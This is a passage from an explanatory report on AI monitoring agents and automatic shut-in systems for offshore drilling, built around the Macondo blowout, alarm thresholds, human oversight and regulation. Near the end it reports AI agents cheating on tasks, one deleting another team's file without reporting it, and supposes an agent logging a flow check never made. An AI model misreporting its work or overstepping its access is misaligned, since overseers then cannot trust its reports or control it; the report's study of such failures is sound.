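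After a fatal explosion on a Black Elk Energy platform in 2012, federal investigators found that fear of losing their jobs had kept contractors from stopping the work. An agent doesn't have that fear, but its supplier is under similar pressure, because it can expect complaints if the agent interrupts too often and blame if it stays silent. The supplier's easiest response is to build an agent that issues many warnings and leaves every decision to the crew. If an accident followed, the log would show what the agent had told the crew, and a worker who had carried on might be in a worse position than with no agent.

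### The captain and the emergency disconnect

After the explosions, the dispute was over the emergency disconnect system (EDS), which takes about a minute to close the blind shear ram and release the riser so that the rig can move away from the well. Chris Pleasant, Transocean's subsea supervisor, ran to the bridge and told the captain, Curt Kuchta, that he was starting it. "Calm down, we're not EDSing," Kuchta replied. Pleasant went ahead at about 9:56, with the backing of BP's Vidrine and Transocean's rig manager Harrell. The control panel responded, but the preventer didn't. The chief counsel's team believed that the explosion had already damaged the cables to the seabed.

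The captain's reaction makes more sense given that crews generally thought of the disconnect as protection for a rig drifting off its position, not as a way to control a well. According to BOEMRE, Transocean's emergency manual gave the captain no defined part in the decision to disconnect. A master mariner who testified as an expert said that a captain would rely on the people on the drill floor. By 9:56 those people were probably dead. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had used the driller's panel to try to disconnect before the explosion.

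The people with written authority may therefore no longer be able to use it. Drilling companies already accept a machine's authority in one such case. When the crew loses contact with the blowout preventer, the deadman system closes the blind shear ram without a human decision or a diagnosis of the well.

### When to close: a rule and its gaps

Before contact is lost, somebody has to weigh a needless closure against a missed kick. Let F be the cost of shutting in a well that has no kick, M the extra cost of leaving a kicking well open, and p the probability of a kick. Leaving the well open costs p × M on average, and closing it costs (1 − p) × F. Closing is cheaper when:

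p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a needless closure costs $1 million, about the cost of a day's work at Macondo, and a missed kick costs $1 billion. The crew should then close the well whenever the chance of a kick exceeds about 0.1%. In its risk assessment for the rig, BP estimated the financial impact of losing control of a well at between $1 billion and $5 billion.

That limit is very low. Holand and Skalle found about one kick every 2,000 hours, so the chance that a kick begins in any given hour is already 0.05%. Any reading only twice as common during a kick as at other times would justify closing the well, and no rig could work that way.

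M is much smaller than the cost of a blowout, because the crew usually catches a kick soon after an automatic system misses it. The cost model that Safe Influx presented in its SPE webinar assumes 0.6 kicks per well and four blowouts per 1,000 wells, or one blowout for every 150 kicks. If a blowout costs $1 billion, leaving a typical kick to an alert crew costs about $6.7 million on average, and the limit rises to 13%. In the illustrative program from the false-alarm arithmetic, only one alarm in 42 is real, or about 2.4%, which is well below that limit.

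F varies too. If the crew closes the well during drilling, the pipe can stick, as it did on 8 March. Closing also lets pressure build up in the well, which can crack the bare rock higher up. Most needless closures delay the work by a few hours, but a small number delay it by weeks, and F has to include both.

| Situation (illustrative figures) | F | M | Close above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every missed kick becomes a $1 billion blowout | $1 million | $1 billion | 0.1% |
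| Alert crew, one kick in 150 becomes a blowout | $1 million | $6.7 million | 13% |
| The same, but one closure in ten sticks the pipe at a cost of $10 million | $2 million | $6.7 million | 23% |
| Macondo at 9:30, one chance in five that a missed kick becomes a blowout | $0.1 million | $200 million | 0.05% |

In the last row, F is low because the pumps were already off and casing lined the well, so the pipe had no bare rock to stick to. Closing the well would have delayed work by a couple of hours. M is high because the preventer was the only barrier left and the crew had missed earlier signs. The usual reasons for hesitating hardly applied, and even a crew that thought a kick very unlikely should have closed the well.

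Shutting the preventer would also have shown whether the reservoir was feeding the well. The crew could no longer have watched the return line for flow, but they could have watched the pressure below the preventer. If that pressure had stayed steady, they could have reopened the well and gone back to checking valves.

Crews can also switch off a system that interrupts them too often, and the formula doesn't account for that. On the *Deepwater Horizon*, Transocean had set the gas detectors to "inhibited", so they could not sound the general alarm automatically. The rig's chief electronics technician testified that this was standard practice. About 20 gas alarms went off on the bridge within minutes that night, but the general alarm sounded only at about 10:00, some 12 minutes after the first gas alarm. BOEMRE thought an automatic alarm would probably have let the men in the pump room move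 somewhere safer. They would have had a minute at most, since the first explosion came 30 to 60 seconds after the first gas alarm.

A needless closure therefore wastes rig time and raises the chance that the system is off when a real kick comes. Suppose a crew disables the system for the rest of the well after three needless closures. A limit that looks right for each closure on its own would then be too low for the well as a whole.

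### How automatic shut-in works

Safe Influx, an Aberdeen company founded in 2018, has published the most detail about a system that closes the well by itself. Its SPE slides list the steps below. The third check apparently comes after the pumps have stopped.

1. Before the job, the oil company and the rig owner agree on the limits, and the driller enters them. Typical limits are a gain of 5 barrels or a 10% rise in flow.
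2. The system reads the rig's existing instruments. When the flow passes the limit, the system waits and checks again.
3. If the flow is still too high, the system raises the drill pipe to move its thick joints clear of the rams, which drillers call spacing out.
4. It stops the motor that turns the pipe, and then the mud pumps.
5. After another delay, it checks the flow a third time.
6. If fluid is still coming, it closes the preventer that the companies chose beforehand.

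The third check amounts to an automatic flow check. A meter that reads a little high while the pumps run may trigger the first steps, but with the pumps off the reading should fall and the preventer should stay open. The false alarm then delays the work by minutes instead of hours. The check doesn't help if something other than the reservoir keeps fluid moving past the meter.

The driller can stop the automated well-control sequence at any point, with an emergency stop or by switching the system off, according to *Engineering, simulator testing help to integrate automated well control into rig control* (Atchison and Dunphy, 2024). Atchison runs Safe Influx, and Dunphy works for the firm that builds its control units. Their system sends instructions alongside the driller's own controls, so the rig's other safeguards keep working. Two processors monitor each other, and if one fails, the other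 takes over.

Weatherford, which sells equipment for managed pressure drilling, adds a less drastic step before this. Its software raises the back-pressure on the well and circulates a small kick out with the preventer open. If the kick exceeds the agreed limits, the software signals Safe Influx's system to shut in the well. Weatherford's *Automated Well Control* describes the handover, and Woodroof's *Rig trial of integration of MPD and automated well control technology completed* reported a successful test of it on a rig in Houston in 2021. It is sensible for software to try back-pressure first because the crew can undo the change within seconds.

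### Results so far

Safe Influx compared its system with drillers on simulators and reported that the volume entering the well was typically 10–20% of the volume in a manual shut-in. If the system triggered at 5 barrels, the drillers must have let in at least 25 to 50. That is plausible, since the kick of 8 March at Macondo reached 35 to 40 barrels. Drillers on a simulator also expect a kick, which should make them quicker than a tired crew at the end of a well. But Safe Influx sells the system it tested, and a simulated kick usually lacks the trip tanks, cranes and diverted returns that confused people on 20 April.

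The field trials have the same limitation, because they have so far taken place only on test rigs. The first was in Aberdeen, funded by what is now called the Net Zero Technology Centre. Atchison and Dunphy later connected the system to rig controls from NOV, a large equipment maker, first on a simulator and then on a test rig in Texas, where a second pump supplied extra flow to simulate a kick. These tests establish that the machinery carries out the steps in order, but they provide little evidence of how often it would do so on a healthy well.

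Automatic shut-in still appears to have no reported commercial use as of late 2026, but related automation has gone further. *Halliburton deploys LOGIX platform on Eni deepwater well in Indonesia* (Mishra, July 2026) describes a deepwater well on which software controlled both the drilling equipment and the back-pressure. That system makes it easier to keep the well in balance, but closing the blowout preventer is a separate task.

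Safe Influx's commercial case for automatic shut-in also leaves out the cost of needless shut-ins. Its cost model includes rig time, insurance, blowouts, oil spills and deaths, and assumes that automation removes 70% of the risk from human error. At the model's figure of $500,000 a day, ten needless shut-ins of half a day each would cost $2.5 million, close to the $3 million it estimates for the six days needed to recover from a real kick.

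### How such systems fail

The engineering firms Wood Group Kenny and Blade Energy Partners examined failures for BSEE, the US offshore regulator, in *Evaluation of Automated Well Safety and Early Kick Detection Technologies* (2015). In workshops, specialists considered how each part of a generic system could fail and rated how likely and how serious each failure would be.

The engineers rated the automatic control in managed pressure drilling as a minor risk to both function and safety. The greatest risks came from the pressure-relief system and from the valves and piping that hold high pressure upstream of the choke. These parts differ from rig to rig and sometimes from job to job, so a company can't rely on the analysis it did for its last rig. The engineers recommended using managed pressure drilling to supplement ordinary well control, not to replace it. The crew should start the standard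 procedures as soon as the system identifies a kick.

The reassuring finding about automatic control applies only to software that adjusts a choke. The engineers held workshops on managed pressure drilling, measuring tools near the drill bit and drill pipe that carries data, but none on machines that close the preventer on their own. Checking a system part by part also finds broken parts much more easily than misunderstandings. On 20 April, a shut-in system with perfect sensors, valves and software could still have closed the well because the crew was emptying a tank.

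Based on Norwegian data, the study estimated that early detection and an automatic response could prevent or lessen the immediate causes of 54% of kicks. Safe Influx uses this figure in its slides to argue for automatic shut-in. But the figure also covers managed pressure drilling, which can stop a kick from starting, while a shut-in system acts only after one has begun. The engineers also concentrated on drilling, because most losses of control in the Gulf happened during drilling and few such technologies existed for other work.

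A reliability certificate may also cover only part of the system. Safe Influx's slides list Safety Integrity Level 2 among the product's assurances. At that level, a safety function fails at most once in every 100 times it has to act. Atchison and Dunphy explain that the control unit could support this level, but that the complete system isn't certified to it because there was no certified rig equipment to connect it to. A shut-in depends on the sensor, hoist, pumps and preventer as well as the computer.

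### Four levels of authority

An agent that monitors a well could have one of four levels of authority over it.

| Authority | Cost if the agent is wrong | Can the crew undo it? | On 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | A moment's attention | Yes | Useful at 9:09, much less so at 9:30 |
| Require an answer before the next step | Minutes | Yes | Would have kept the pumps off at 9:14 |
| Shut in unless overruled | Hours, sometimes weeks | Usually | Could have closed the well by 9:34, if nobody had overruled it |
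| Shut in outright | Hours, sometimes weeks | Usually | Could have closed the well by 9:15, but probably also at 8:30, needlessly |

An unneeded warning does little harm, so an agent can issue one on fairly weak evidence, as long as it doesn't warn so often that people stop listening. Nobody had noticed at 9:09 that the drill pipe pressure was rising with the pumps off, and a warning might have prompted someone to check the return line. At 9:30 the crew was already discussing the pressures, so a warning would have helped only if the agent had named a kick as the likely cause and asked for a flow check.

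An agent that requires an answer can delay the next step until it gets one. At 9:14 the pumps were stopped and the crew was about to restart them. An agent could have kept them off until someone reported on the flow, which would have taken a few minutes. An agent should be much more reluctant to stop running pumps during drilling, because that can itself let a kick in.

The answer has to be a measurement, because an explanation can be true, as the one about the trip tank was, and still lead people to miss a kick. No one could honestly have reported "No flow behind the tank upstream of the fork for five minutes." BP estimated the flow at nine barrels, or about 380 gallons, a minute, so anyone who looked in the right place should have seen it.

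An agent with authority to shut in the well unless overruled announces a countdown first. If it had started a two-minute countdown when the pumps stopped at 9:31, by BP's timing, the annular preventer would have closed before 9:34, about four minutes before gas entered the riser. But Revette believed that the well was sound and that the problem was in the pipework. If he could have cancelled the countdown by pressing a button, he probably would have. Requiring a second person's agreement might not have changed much, since Anderson and Vidrine believed the same thing. Here too, it would help if the crew could cancel only by reporting a flow check.

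A system with the authority to shut in the well would not have depended on what anyone believed. With a working flow meter, a system like Safe Influx's could have detected flow with the pumps off shortly after 9:08 and closed the well. But when the crew first emptied a trip tank at about 8:30, the extra flow set off an alarm. A shut-in system with a similar limit would probably have stopped the pumps, detected the tank's contents still running past the meter, and closed the blowout preventer on a well that wasn't flowing. The crew would then have had good reason to switch the system off, about 20 minutes before the reservoir began to flow.

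The crew probably would not have been running it anyway. The trials covered drilling, and Safe Influx's slides list casing, cementing and pressure tests as future work.

An agent's authority should also depend on how easily people can undo its action. The crew can reopen an annular preventer or a pipe ram, but the blind shear ram cuts the pipe, and an emergency disconnect separates the rig from the well. Transocean's handbook reserved the shear ram for "exceptional circumstances". An agent might reasonably be allowed to sound the general alarm on its own, since people can silence it in seconds, but have no authority over the shear ram beyond what the deadman already has.

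For a displacement like Macondo's, the second and third levels work best together. The agent would hold the pumps off and ask for a flow check, and if no result came within a few minutes, it would close the annular preventer. It could do this without being certain of the cause, as long as the pressure was rising with the pumps off and nobody had shown that the well wasn't flowing. During drilling through bare rock, where closing the preventer can make the pipe stick, the agent should probably only ask for a flow check and leave the preventer open.

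### Who sets the limits

Safe Influx and Weatherford both have the customer agree on the limits before work starts. That helps because nobody on the rig floor at 9:30 was in a good position to weigh a billion-dollar loss against a late cement job, while people in a meeting weeks earlier could have done it calmly. But the people in such meetings work for companies that pay for every needless shut-in.

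The financial pressure at Macondo was considerable. The rig should have started on another well a month and a half earlier, and the delay was costing BP more than half a million dollars a day in leasing fees, according to NPR's *Oil rig mechanic managers argued before blast* (2010). That comes to over $20 million. Steve Tink, a BP safety official, told the hearing that the safest operations are also the most efficient. That may well be true over many wells. On a single evening, though, the cost of stopping is certain and immediate, while the benefit shows only if a kick is under way.

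Staff incentives also favored saving money. BOEMRE found that 12 of 13 performance reviews of BP staff involved in Macondo measured cost savings. Transocean based 60% of its rig workers' bonuses on cost-related items and 20% on safety. BP listed a well-control problem at the well as a cost risk instead of a health and safety risk. BOEMRE found no statement by BP staff that they had knowingly traded safety for money, and no sign that Transocean directly rewarded people for putting off maintenance. But the limit for stopping work can rise without anyone knowingly making that trade. After two needless stops, someone may suggest raising it from 5 barrels to 10, and after two more, to 20.

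The limit also depends on who bears the cost. If a company expects to pay only half the cost of a disaster, because insurers, partners and the public will bear the rest, then under the formula it will tolerate roughly twice the probability of disaster before closing the well. No such calculation properly accounts for the people who work above the well.

Regulators could treat the agent's limits as part of the plan that a company submits. US rules already require approval for the step-by-step displacement procedure and the criteria for passing a negative pressure test. Requiring approval for the agent's limits too, and fresh approval to loosen them, would take that decision away from the rig floor when being careful costs the most. The CSB's argument about barriers suggests that the limits should tighten automatically when the preventer is the only barrier left, whatever the schedule.

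The *Deepwater Horizon*'s diverter was still set for ordinary work when the well blew out. Someone had apparently lined up the valves to send diverted fluid to the mud gas separator, perhaps to avoid spilling oil-based mud into the Gulf. That was the right choice for a small kick, but the crew had only six to nine minutes to change it between the first mud on the rig floor and the explosion, and Transocean's procedure for gas in the riser did not specifically recommend the overboard line until its ninth step. A shut-in limit that suits weeks of drilling should likewise be reviewed before a crew starts replacing mud with seawater.

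## Whether people can supervise an automated monitor, and what regulators require

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling objected that safety on the rig had depended on the right person looking at the right data at the right moment. An AI agent can watch the data instead, but companies that install one usually say that a person will supervise it and step in if it fails. Safety then depends on that person looking at the agent at the right moment. The supervisor has to watch the well, as the driller at Macondo did, and also judge whether the agent is reading it correctly, after months in which it nearly always was.

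### Why people stop checking

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth, working for the Royal Air Force, had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report any double step. They missed about 15% in the first half hour and more than 25% after that.

Automating the monitoring can make this worse. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to catch any faults the system missed. Those whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of the missed faults, while those whose system switched between good and poor reliability caught 82%. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. So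 the faults were easy enough to see, but volunteers checked the gauges less when they were busy and the system seemed steady.

The more reliable automation is, the less attention people pay to it and the less able they are to take over when it fails. Mica Endsley, a specialist in situational awareness, calls this the automation conundrum. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) explains the conundrum and reviews 12 papers on human oversight, mostly about vehicles, ships and robots.

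A drilling crew would see an agent fail far less often than the volunteers did. The illustrative program from the false-alarm arithmetic catches 98% of kicks and gives a false alarm in 2% of the hours without a kick. At the 2007–2009 rate of one kick every 186 days, a driller on duty a quarter of the time would work through a kick about once every two years and hear more than 40 false alarms a year. The program would miss a kick during that driller's shifts about once a century, on average.

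The driller would therefore learn that the program's alarms are usually wrong and that its silence is always right. These lessons are accurate but dangerous. Through automation bias (accepting a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking), the crew would come to trust the silence, which they would have to doubt during a kick like Macondo's.

Operators' skills fade along with their attention. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a company automates, the more training its operators need for the rare moments when they must intervene. A driller who no longer adds up the barrels will be less practiced at it when the agent has the wrong volumes. An article in Drilling Contractor (2024) pointed out that companies also tend to leave people the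 jobs that are too complex, rare or irregular to automate. Replacing mud with seawater at the end of a well is an example.

Better AI doesn't remove the problem. Christian Markussen of DNV, a Norwegian firm that certifies ships and offshore equipment, drew on Endsley's work to argue that the more capable a system is, the harder it is for people to understand it and compensate for its shortcomings (Markussen (2024), in *Responsible use of AI i the petroleum industry*). Having the agent explain its reasoning in words doesn't solve this either, because the explanation comes from the system the supervisor is supposed to be checking. At Macondo, a fluent explanation persuaded people to accept the failed test.

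### What auditors found on an automated rig

No experiment appears to have measured how well drillers supervise a kick detector over months of real work. The nearest evidence comes from an audit of the *Transocean Enabler*, a rig drilling for Equinor in the Barents Sea. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (now Havtil) visited in October 2021, interviewed 13 people, and reported its findings in *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021).

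Drillers told the auditors they stayed in the chair for three to six hours at a time, and sometimes for the whole shift. Transocean had no guidance on the maximum time. Mackworth's volunteers got noticeably worse at detecting signals after 30 minutes.

Automatic mode was the default, and some interviewees said the threshold for taking manual control was high. The contract may help explain this. Equinor required the rig to use the automation, and measured Transocean partly on speed and on how efficiently it used the system. The auditors saw 28 small performance indicators that timed individual operations in minutes and seconds. A driller who switched to manual control because something felt wrong would have risked a worse score. To keep ahead of schedule, the crew also ran so many jobs in parallel that the auditors thought it could reduce vigilance. Parallel jobs had spoiled the readings at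 Macondo.

The rig's local procedures didn't describe its early kick detection function, and Transocean couldn't show that it had analysed whether people could take in the alarms and respond in time. Suppliers and engineers had also made about 300 software updates and fixes since the system was installed. Each one could change when the system was likely to be wrong, so even an attentive driller's experience of it could go out of date.

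Equinor and Transocean had run many workshops in which drillers helped to design the screens, and the auditors praised this. But good screen design doesn't make up for having to watch the screens for six hours at a stretch. The audit covered one rig five years ago, and its findings came mostly from interviews, so it can't show how often supervision fails, but it does show the conditions in which a company's "human in the loop" may be working.

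### How many minutes a person needs

Saghafian and colleagues cite a review which found that people in automated cars need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they can take over. A driller can't see the bottom of the well the way a driver can see the road.

Johnsen and Park suggest allowing about ten minutes, based on an alarm-design guideline that an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour. The figure is rough because the guideline is more a limit on workload than a measurement of how long people take to understand a surprise. At that pace, an operator would have needed more than three hours to handle the 20 or so gas alarms that reached the *Deepwater Horizon*'s bridge within minutes.

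They suggest an exceptional minimum of two minutes, the time the pilots of US Airways Flight 1549 took to decide what to do after birds disabled their engines over New York in 2009. The pilots were very experienced, had an excellent cockpit, and knew at once that the engines had failed.

According to BP's model, gas at Macondo passed the blowout preventer at about 9:38 p.m., and the annular preventer needed about 45 seconds to close. The table shows how long the crew would have had to understand the problem and decide what to do if an agent had alerted them at various points.

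| Agent hands over at | What it could have pointed to | Minutes left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 9:09 | Flow lasting too long after the pumps stopped | 28 |
| 9:14 | Pressure up about 250 psi with the pumps off | 23 |
| 9:27 | Different pressures on the drill pipe and the kill line | 10 |
| 9:31 | The same mismatch, with the pumps now off | 6 |
| 9:38 | Pressure back after the crew had bled it off | None |

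A warning by 9:14 would have left enough time even under the ten-minute guideline. A warning at 9:27 would have left just enough, and one at 9:31 would have left enough only for people who reacted as quickly as the pilots of Flight 1549. The crew took about ten minutes to close the preventer after stopping the pumps to investigate, which fits the guideline.

The time a crew needs also depends on what they believe when the alarm sounds. Someone who thinks the well may be flowing only needs to look at the return line. The Macondo crew thought the cement had passed its test, so they would first have had to give up that belief. An agent can save a crew some time by stating that the barrier may have failed and listing the readings that suggest it.

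Johnsen and Park argue that operators should not be blamed if they had less than three to ten minutes to understand a new situation, especially if their displays or training were poor. By that standard, the crew's conduct after 9:30 looks more forgivable than the chief counsel's team found it. But the signs were already on the crew's screens during the half hour before that, and nothing drew attention to them. Better software could have helped most then.

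### Holding the well while someone catches up

If people need ten minutes and have only six, the automation has to provide the extra time. Rodica Mihai's team at NORCE has a method for this called Safe Mode Management. Havtil reports that when something unexpected happens, the system moves to a temporary safe state instead of shutting down abruptly or suddenly handing full control to the operator. The operator then has time to assess the situation before taking manual control.

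A safe state would help with some of the team's three "what if" scenarios more than with others. When an autonomous system acts on uncertain data and the driller can't step in fast enough, a safe state provides the extra time the driller needs. A supervisor who loses track of an AI-based managed pressure system would only have more time to look at the same uninformative screen, so the display has to change as well. A safe state can't correct errors in a drilling plan written by a language model, so people have to find those before the job starts.

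The difficult part is choosing the safe state, because it depends on which barriers are working. Stopping the pumps during drilling can let a kick in unless a managed pressure system tightens the choke to compensate. At Macondo the reservoir went on flowing after the crew stopped the pumps at 9:08. With the mud partly gone and the cement leaking, the only safe state was a closed blowout preventer. Closing the annular preventer at 9:31 would have given the crew hours instead of six minutes. The company therefore has to decide the safe state for each stage of the job before it begins.

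Something also has to trigger the safe state. Linn Iren Vestly Bergh of Havtil described a different "what if" in slides for a conference of offshore regulators (Bergh, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*). An AI system carries out a series of commands whenever it detects a kick, but its training data contained too few unusual cases. When a kick produces a combination of readings that the system doesn't recognise, it does nothing, and if it is confident that there is no kick, it won't call for human help either. Macondo would have been such a case for a detector that had learned to expect falling drill pipe pressure.

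Simple conditions that don't depend on the agent's judgment are a better trigger. A company could require the safe state whenever the returns bypass the last working flow meter, a data channel drops out, or the pressure rises with the pumps off. At Macondo, the pressure rose with the pumps off twice in half an hour.

### The incidents that nobody counts

At the regulator's request, the Norwegian research institute SINTEF studied how drilling companies report problems with automation. *Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations* (Ottermo, Wille and colleagues, 2021) draws on documents, interviews with people from the industry and a workshop. The researchers found that companies reported downtime most systematically, while the reporting of other problems depended heavily on who was on duty.

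People rarely or never reported several things that would matter a great deal for a monitoring agent, including mixing up decimal points or units, typing in wrong values, and receiving wrong limits from another company. Crews also overrode or chose not to use functions because these caused stoppages and error messages. People often sorted out odd readings by phone and kept no record. On some equipment the driller could press a button to mark a moment when something seemed wrong, but no rule required anyone to follow it up.

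Crews reported some cases of forgetting to turn an automated function back on after maintenance. This problem deserves more attention, because an agent that is switched off looks the same as one that has found nothing unless the screen shows the difference.

The companies reasonably objected to more reporting because drillers already had too much to do, and writing up small deviations could distract them from the well. The companies wanted the systems to report automatically. An agent could easily log every alarm that a crew dismissed, every limit that someone changed and what the well did next. Ottermo and colleagues also wondered whether the companies' focus on whose equipment caused the downtime was affecting what people wrote. They recommended one standard system for the industry, with shared categories.

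Four years later Havtil still had no criteria for reporting an AI-related incident. No company had reported one and nobody had investigated one, according to Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*. This lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because an industry that doesn't record overrides and wrong inputs will have no AI incidents on file whether its systems are good or bad.

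### What Havtil found among developers and managers

The article summarises a paper by three of the regulator's staff, Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who drew on audits, meetings and commissioned studies going back to 2018. Many developers and managers told them the systems would be safe because a person would always be there to detect a problem and intervene. Few seemed to know the research on how badly humans do this. Lootz and colleagues rarely saw anyone assess whether users would trust a system too much or too little.

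Many developers had come from other industries and knew little about major accidents offshore. Some had never heard that Norwegian rules require companies to qualify new technology, which means testing it against set criteria to show that it meets the safety requirements. When drillers or other users took part in a project, they sometimes joined late or concentrated on normal operations, so nobody asked how the system would perform during an accident. Risk assessments tended to cover one system and one user, although a driller's cabin contains several people and many systems. Suppliers didn't always tell buyers when they changed or updated the software.

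Lootz and colleagues also met developers who knew the hazards well and wanted to test thoroughly. Some disagreed openly about language models that answer questions from company documents. One group thought highly of them, and the other opposed using them in high-risk work because a small change in wording could distort safety-critical information.

The paper doesn't give the number of projects or companies behind these observations, and Havtil chooses its audits by risk, so the worst cases may be over-represented. Havtil's staff also have a professional interest in stricter risk management. But the *Enabler* audit had documented several of the same weaknesses in detail, as did an audit at the end of 2025.

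### What changed in 2026

Havtil audited Vår Energi, an oil company on the Norwegian shelf, from 10 to 12 December 2025. On 5 February 2026, it ordered the company to write criteria for developing, testing and using automated drilling technology before putting the systems into use, and to submit a plan within two weeks (Havtil, 2026). Havtil had been giving advice on the subject for years, including to Vår Energi in 2024.

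According to the audit report, Vår Energi had no process for qualifying new technology. It treated two of the systems, NOVOS and DrillTronics, as proven because the industry had used them since 2017, and it relied on suppliers' assessments and good reports from other users. It recognised that three others, including Halliburton's LogiX Orchestra, needed qualification, but it used its general change-management procedure for them. Its risk assessments didn't clearly show the risk of a major accident.

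SINTEF's study suggests that the industry mostly recorded downtime rather than what went wrong, so the industry's use of it since 2017 is probably not good evidence.

Vår Energi expected its crews to monitor the automation and step in when necessary. Havtil replied that in earlier audits it had seen automated drilling systems that, in several situations, didn't present information in a way that let crews intervene effectively. The audit relied on documents, presentations and three interviews with managers, so it tested the company's preparation, not its crews' behaviour. Enforcement was new in 2026, and it came before an accident. The systems were for automated drilling in general, and no published order appears to concern an agent that watches for kicks. Havtil also doesn't appear to have published an investigation that names an AI failure as a cause.

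The industry's view of the job is also changing. Drilling Contractor reported that at a panel in August 2026, a speaker named Carroll said people would move from making individual decisions to setting how automated systems behave, such as whether they should be aggressive or conservative. That suits people better than watching a screen for hours. But it turns the driller's judgment into a setting someone chooses in advance, and an aggressive setting will look successful on most wells.

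### Testing the supervisor as well as the agent

Parasuraman's volunteers did much better when the automation sometimes performed visibly badly. Airports use the same idea when they insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, to keep screeners alert and to let managers count how many of the fakes they catch.

A drilling company could test its supervisors with fake data on a simulator that uses the well's own dimensions and the agent's real screens. Faking data on a live well would be unsafe, because it could hide a real kick or lead the driller to close the preventer for nothing. In the simulation, the agent would stay silent during some kicks and give a plausible wrong explanation for others. The company would then know how many of the agent's misses its supervisors catch and how long they take, figures that nobody seems to publish.

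Some of the planted failures should be false statements by the agent. In tests for Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety results launched in December 2026, general-purpose agents cheated to finish ordinary tasks in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One of the agents deleted a file that another team needed and filed no report. None of these tests took place on a rig, but an agent told to get a flow check before the pumps restart could similarly record a check that nobody had made.

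### Norway's rules

On 21 May 2025 Havtil wrote to oil companies, rig owners and onshore plants to explain how its existing regulations apply to AI. Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) creates no new law. Havtil holds that the regulations already cover AI because they state what a company must achieve and let it choose the technology.

Several of them bear directly on a monitoring agent:

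- An agent that forms part of a safety barrier must meet the same requirements for reliability, robustness and independence as any other barrier.
- People must be able to supervise it. The screen has to show the limits and uncertainties of its results, and support quick action in both normal and critical situations.
- The company must provide enough competent staff to monitor and control the work at all times, and must train and drill them.
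- Tests must represent the conditions in which the agent will work, and must include failures and accidents as well as normal operations.
- The company must keep records of the data and the testing, and let the regulator see them. It must also watch for a model that gets worse over time.

The independence requirement is the most demanding, because a company could hardly count an agent that shares the driller's sensors as a separate barrier. Another rule requires companies to choose solutions that reduce uncertainty when they know too little about the effects of a technology. Applied strictly, this rule would favour a physical calculation with a known error over a language model that performs better on average but fails unpredictably.

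The letter gives no numbers, so companies have to decide for themselves how many staff are enough, how many wells one person may watch and for how long, and how many false alarms are too many. Havtil has acknowledged that its regulations may lack references to good norms and industry standards for AI (Havtil's *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor*). DNV, which studied the subject for the regulator, called for common guidelines (DNV's *Understanding the safety impact of AI in offshore industries*). Until those exist, two companies could interpret the same rule very differently, and each would learn only at an audit whether it was right.

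### The EU's AI Act and whether it reaches a rig

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, and stop or override it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. This last duty is sensible but weak, since knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it. The Act also requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

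It is uncertain whether a well-monitoring agent counts as high-risk. Lootz and colleagues expect AI in the offshore industry to qualify, because they read the Act's definition of critical infrastructure as covering energy production. NORCE takes the same view of autonomous drilling in *Many potential usages for AI techniques from drilling*. But the Act's list is narrower. It covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but it doesn't mention oil. A gas well might count as part of the gas supply, but that is harder to argue for an exploration well, which may never produce anything. A supplier could also argue that an agent that only advises the driller isn't a safety component.

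It is also uncertain where and when the rules will apply. Norway isn't an EU member and adopts such laws through the European Economic Area. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure.

If the Act does apply, suppliers will have to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure. They would not have to report a kick that the agent missed and the driller caught, though this is the kind of event an industry most needs to learn from.

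### US rules and the joint guidance of December 2025

US offshore rules appear to contain nothing specific to AI. Companies must manage the risks of changes to equipment and procedures, a requirement that should cover installing an agent. The monitoring rules require qualified people who can follow the data, but don't address whether those people would notice if the agent failed.

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its Australian counterpart, with partner agencies in several other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and valves. The guidance isn't binding and is mainly about security. But it advises owners to consider whether they need AI, test it before connecting it to live equipment,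 keep people responsible for decisions, and build in a safe fallback. It also warns that staff may lose the skills to run the plant without AI, and that large language models are unsuitable for making safety decisions.

On a rig, this would mean that a language-model agent could tell the driller it suspected a kick, while a separate, simpler system closed the valve. But a driller may leave a well open because the agent offered a harmless explanation for the warning signs. The agent would then have influenced a safety decision without formally making one, and the guidance doesn't settle whether that is acceptable.

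| Rules | Force | Main demand on a monitoring agent | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's offshore regulations, as Havtil applies them to AI | Binding | Tests that include accidents; independence if it is a barrier; a display that people can supervise | Staffing numbers, false-alarm limits, standards for AI |
| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems, once the duties apply | A design that lets people understand, stop and override it | Whether drilling counts |
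| US offshore rules | Binding | Automatic, continuous monitoring, with people on the rig floor | Anything specific to AI |
| Joint guidance of December 2025 | Advisory | A safe fallback; no safety decisions by language models | Advice that shapes a person's safety decision |

Norway's regulator, Havtil, comes closest to asking for evidence that supervision works. It wants test criteria that cover how people, the AI and the organisation perform together, including in accidents. A company could meet this by running simulated kicks that test its own drillers as well as the agent.
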